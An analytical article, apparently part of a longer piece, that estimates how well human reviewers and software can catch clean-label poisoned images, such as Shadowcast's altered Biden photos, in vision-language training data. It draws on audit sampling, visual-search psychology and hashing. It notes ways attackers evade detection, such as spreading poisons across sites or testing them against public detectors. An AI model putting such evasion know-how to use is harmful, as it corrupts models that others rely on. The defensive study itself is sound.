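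After LAION-5B was released, researchers found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and its publisher released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Almost anyone who opened such an image would have recognised the problem, so people had probably looked at only a tiny part of the dataset before then. Reviewers are far less likely to notice noise of a few brightness levels.

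Independent auditors also work on samples. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined it for privacy risks. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) looked for signs that image or website owners had refused scraping or AI training. For lack of storage and computing power, that audit covered only subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million pairs, and only the pairs with English captions. The larger subset is 1% of the full collection. Neither audit set out to find altered pixels.

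Some audits no longer need a human viewer. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a model answers a list of questions about an image using only visible evidence. The audit measures the share of answers that support the caption. The accompanying release has 325.6 million captions from DataComp.

A clean-label poison should pass a check of this kind because its caption is true, but feature collision could expose it. A model that uses the attacker's vision encoder might identify one of Shadowcast's altered photographs of Joe Biden as Donald Trump and reject the caption. CLIP filtering could give the pair a lower score for the same reason, though two politicians in suits may be similar enough for the poison to pass. None of these papers tested either possibility.

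Human spot checks are still practical for small sets. *Multi-PA* (2024), a benchmark that tests how vision-language models handle private information, first automatically filtered out unusable images, about 22% of one source. People then checked about 1% of the remaining images to confirm that they fitted the questions written for them.

### How long a full inspection takes

Given a few clean images for reference, the students in Liu and colleagues' study took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images, or 3.3 seconds per image. The table shows how long larger collections would take at that speed, with a person-year defined as 2,000 working hours.

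| Collection | Images | Time at 3.3 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast's clean training data | 3,500 | 3.2 hours |
| A hypothetical instruction-tuning set | 665,000 | 610 hours |
| ImageNet, competition version | 1.35 million | 1,240 hours |
| CommonPool, the larger audited subset | 128 million | 59 person-years |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 2,700 person-years |
| CommonPool, complete | 12.8 billion | 5,900 person-years |

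These estimates are low because they leave out breaks, zooming in and second looks at doubtful images. Reviewing even the 3% of LAION-5B that software marked as unsafe, about 175 million images, would take 80 person-years.

One person could inspect Shadowcast's 3,500 images in a morning. Xu and colleagues chose clean-label poisons with such sets in mind. They note that fine-tuning data is often much better curated than the web data used for a model's initial training, so it matters more that each poison's text matches its picture.

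### A few poisons among thousands of ordinary images

Suppose that someone has added Shadowcast's 50 poisons to the 3,500 clean images, and a reviewer examines all 3,550. The reviewer has a few clean images for reference and does as well as the students, who flagged 49.4% of the images from noise-based evasion attacks and 12.46% of unaltered images. The expected share of poisons among the flagged images is

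$$\frac{50\times 0.494}{50\times 0.494+3{,}500\times 0.1246}=\frac{24.7}{24.7+436.1}\approx 5\%.$$

About 18 clean images are flagged for every poisoned one. False alarms outnumber correct detections because the dataset has 70 times as many clean images as poisoned ones.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Students flagged fewer than 5.5% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would raise the share of poisons among the flagged images to 11%. But the students found noise harder to spot in ImageNet's complex scenes, so a reviewer of such photographs would probably catch fewer than 25 of the poisons.

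A second reviewer helps less than the table indicates. Its figures are based on the assumption that two reviewers make mistakes independently, but a grainy photograph is likely to look suspicious to both.

| Procedure | Poisons flagged, out of 50 | Clean images flagged, out of 3,500 | Poisons as a share of flagged images | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25 | 436 | 5% | 3.3 hours |
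| Two reviewers, either may flag | 37 | 818 | 4% | 6.5 hours |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 12 | 54 | 18% | 6.5 hours |

A curator could discard everything that the single reviewer flagged, which would remove an eighth of the clean data and leave about 25 of the 50 poisons. Shadowcast with 30 poisons still succeeded on over 60% of the test pictures in its two label-swapping tasks, so removing half of the poisons may weaken the attack without stopping it.

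To learn whether a dataset contains any poisons at all, a reviewer needs to look at far fewer images. If a share p of the images are poisons and the reviewer's hit rate is h, the chance of flagging at least one poison in a random sample of n images is about

$$1-(1-ph)^n.$$

With p at 1.4% and h at 0.494, a reviewer who checks a sample of 100 images has about a 50% chance of flagging at least one poisoned image. The reviewer would also flag about 12 clean images and would need a way to tell them from the poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 430 images, which would take 24 minutes and produce about 53 false alarms. A 1% spot check, the share used for *Multi-PA*, would cover 36 of the 3,550 images and have a 22% chance of flagging a poisoned image.

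The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so if an attack needs poisons to make up 1.4% of the data, 430 random images are as informative about a collection of 665,000 as about one of 3,550. If the attack works with a share of 0.01%, the same 95% chance requires checking about 61,000 images, which takes about 56 hours and produces about 7,600 false alarms. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence only against attacks that need a substantial share of the data.

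All these figures use rates from students whom the researchers had told to look for suspicious images. Tampering was also common in the experiments, while in the Shadowcast example one image in 71 is altered.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

Airport screeners and radiologists also look through many ordinary images for a few that matter. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

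The rarity of targets also affects experts at their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) spent nine months adding 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

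The usual explanation of the low-prevalence effect is that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one but can still tell targets from other things equally well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' cut-off for reporting one shifted by a large amount, 1.8 standard deviations measured across observers, while sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, and the shift was larger when prevalence differed more between conditions.

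The true average shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. Most of the low-prevalence tests used rates between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%. Shadowcast's 1.4% is near the edge of the well-studied range, but 50 poisons in a set of 665,000 would be one image in 13,300, far below that range.

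Detection may be much worse when targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how easy each was to recognise.

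A rough calculation suggests that the effect could raise the share of poisons that reviewers miss from about half to about two thirds. The radiologists' error rates imply that their cut-off moved by about 0.44 standard deviations, measured from the midpoint between the normal and the cancer cases. If the students' cut-off moved as far in the same direction and their sensitivity stayed the same, their hit rate would fall from 49% to 32% and their false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 5.6%. They would flag about 16 of the 50 poisons and 195 clean images, so the flagged pile would be less than half its previous size, with a slightly higher share of poisons (8%).

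Dataset reviewers might not become more cautious, however. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after each trial whether they were right, which a dataset reviewer rarely learns. They also discuss experiments in which people classified ambiguous images one at a time. Without feedback, people did the opposite and widened a category as its members became rare. Someone who sees hundreds of clean photographs in a row might therefore start to flag ordinary grain or compression. Looking for faint noise resembles both kinds of task in some ways, and experiments on poisoned images have not varied how rare the poisons are.

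### Attempts to make people find rare targets

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer and found that people who missed a target often knew it had been present but had answered too quickly. Reviewing software can easily offer the same option. But haste isn't the only cause, since forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect in a harder search through X-ray images of luggage.

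*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other attempts to improve search. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Splitting the display into halves did not help either, and having two people search the same display has had mixed results.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where the T was. The students then found more of the ordinary targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. A follow-up experiment suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

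The same method would be easy to apply to image data. A curator could make altered copies of clean images, mix them into the review queue and remove them afterwards. This would measure each reviewer's hit rate on the actual dataset, which would be more useful than a rate taken from computer science students. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

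But the planted images would have to resemble the real poisons. When the students searched for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. A reviewer who practises on fine speckle may get no better at finding coarser patterns that survive compression. There is also contrary evidence from medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, adding bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment helped people find more rare targets but also increased false alarms.

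Changing what people believe about their own performance has a similar drawback. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked untrained participants to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which showed cancer. Some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice the supposed average. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no reports, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without) did not change.

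More false alarms may be acceptable in dataset review than in breast screening, where a false alarm leads to further tests for a healthy patient. A curator who wrongly flags a photograph can look at it again or leave it out. In one experiment, the low-prevalence effect disappeared when participants had to pick the item that looked most like the target from every display, whether or not a target was there. That instruction might suit curators better than airports. A curator could ask for the most suspicious image on each page of 20, which would reduce 3,550 images to 178 for closer inspection. Every page without a poisoned image would produce a false alarm, and at least one poisoned image would be missed on any page with two.

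### Tiredness, small pictures and careless answers

A three-hour inspection also requires sustained concentration. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than asking reviewers to be less cautious.

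Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratories may not occur when clinicians read mammograms, perhaps because finding disease matters to them. In the team's own experiments, participants missed fewer cancers after learning why the task was medically important. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching for cancers. Checking stock photographs for noise is probably closer to the letter search, so reviewers may benefit from knowing what a poisoned model could do.

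Reviewers can save time by viewing a page of thumbnails, but shrinking the pictures hides fine noise. A screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels holds 153 photographs reduced from 224 pixels square to 112. Enlarging the originals to 448 pixels square makes the noise easier to see, but only eight then fit on the screen. Thumbnails are still good enough for finding pasted squares or strange colours.

Hiring people online would provide more viewing time, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they gave up on the site because the 200 completed questionnaires contained near-random answers. They had paid $0.50 for each questionnaire of 20 image pairs and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. At that price, having one person look once at every image in LAION-5B would cost about $146 million, and doing the same for 665,000 images would cost about $17,000.

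A reviewer who answers at random flags the same share of poisons as of clean images. In Shadowcast's training set, such a reviewer would flag 1,775 images, of which 1.4% would be poisons, the same share as in the full dataset. A high approval rate evidently didn't guarantee careful work. Liu and colleagues knew the answers were worthless only because they had included pairs with an obvious correct answer, so any paid review needs such checks. The bird experiment on Prolific suggests that online workers can do the task under better conditions.

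### Originals, hashes and records of origin

When Liu and colleagues showed students the original alongside each image, the students flagged 62.0% of the noise-based evasion images instead of 49.4%, and their overall false-alarm rate fell from 12.46% to 5.23%. They took 4.6 seconds per pair instead of 3.3 seconds per image. At these rates, reviewing the set with 50 poisons would take about four and a half hours and flag 214 images, of which 31 (14%) would be poisons.

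A curator who has a trusted original of every image has little need for a person to compare the copies with the originals. Software can subtract one file from the other and detect a change of a single level in a pixel value, or the curator can train on the originals and delete the copies. Side-by-side inspection is useful mainly when two copies exist and nobody knows which is authentic. LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicates, so some images may have a second copy in the same dataset, though differences in cropping and compression would complicate the comparison.

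CommonPool's curators released a table of links, captions and metadata that includes a hash (a short code computed from the file) for each image. Everyone who uses the collection has to download the images again from the web, so an attacker who controls one of the websites can replace an image after the curators have processed it. Changing even one pixel normally changes an exact hash, so the user can reject the replacement. However, the user will also reject images that a website has merely recompressed, and an image that was already poisoned when the curators computed its hash will pass the check.

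Perceptual hashes are designed to stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, and Liu and colleagues' measurements show that they do so under attack. The nine noise-based evasion attacks changed one such hash, pHash, by an average of 0.6 to 3.8, presumably out of the usual 64 bits, while the Instagram-style filter changed it by 11.2. A perceptual hash is therefore poor at detecting noise but good for finding an unaltered copy of a suspect picture.

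Records of where each image came from could help a curator who detects one poison find others. Suppose all 50 poisons came from one website. The random check of 430 images has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of them, and a curator who traces the flagged images to their sources could then inspect everything else from that site. The 53 false alarms would lead to other sites, where closer inspection should find nothing. The audit of consent in CommonPool already worked both by individual sample and by web domain. An attacker can defeat this method by spreading the poisons over many sites, though that takes more effort. None of these papers measured how many poisons such records would help to find.

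### Letting software choose what people see

Automated screening can make human review shorter and more accurate by raising the share of poisons among the images people see. Suppose a detector keeps 80% of the poisons and 10% of the clean images. The reviewer then has 390 images to judge instead of 3,550, and 40 of them are poisons. At the students' rates, the reviewer would flag about 20 poisons and 44 clean images in 21 minutes. Poisons would make up 31% of the flagged images, compared with 5% without the detector. The low-prevalence effect should also be weaker, because about one image in ten would be a poison.

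However, the detector misses ten poisoned images and the reviewer misses about 20 more, which leaves about 30 in the dataset. The detector flags so few images that a curator could examine each one for a minute at high magnification and finish in six and a half hours. Magnification should improve detection, but the studies of perturbed images don't measure by how much.

Whether a detector can reach 80% depends on the attack. GPT-4o and the frequency detector tested on CIFAR-10 both missed many of the subtlest changes. Attackers can also test their poisons against any public detector before releasing them.

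Reviewers can also use captions to choose which images to inspect, because perturbing the pixels doesn't change the captions. Xu and colleagues had one model describe each picture and another rewrite the description so that it clearly conveyed the attacker's concept, for example by naming Joe Biden or by listing the protein and vitamins in a meal. In a general set of 3,500 descriptions, 50 that name the same politician should stand out in a simple word count, and a reviewer could check those 50 pictures within an hour at a minute each. The count would not help in a web collection that already holds thousands of pictures of Biden.
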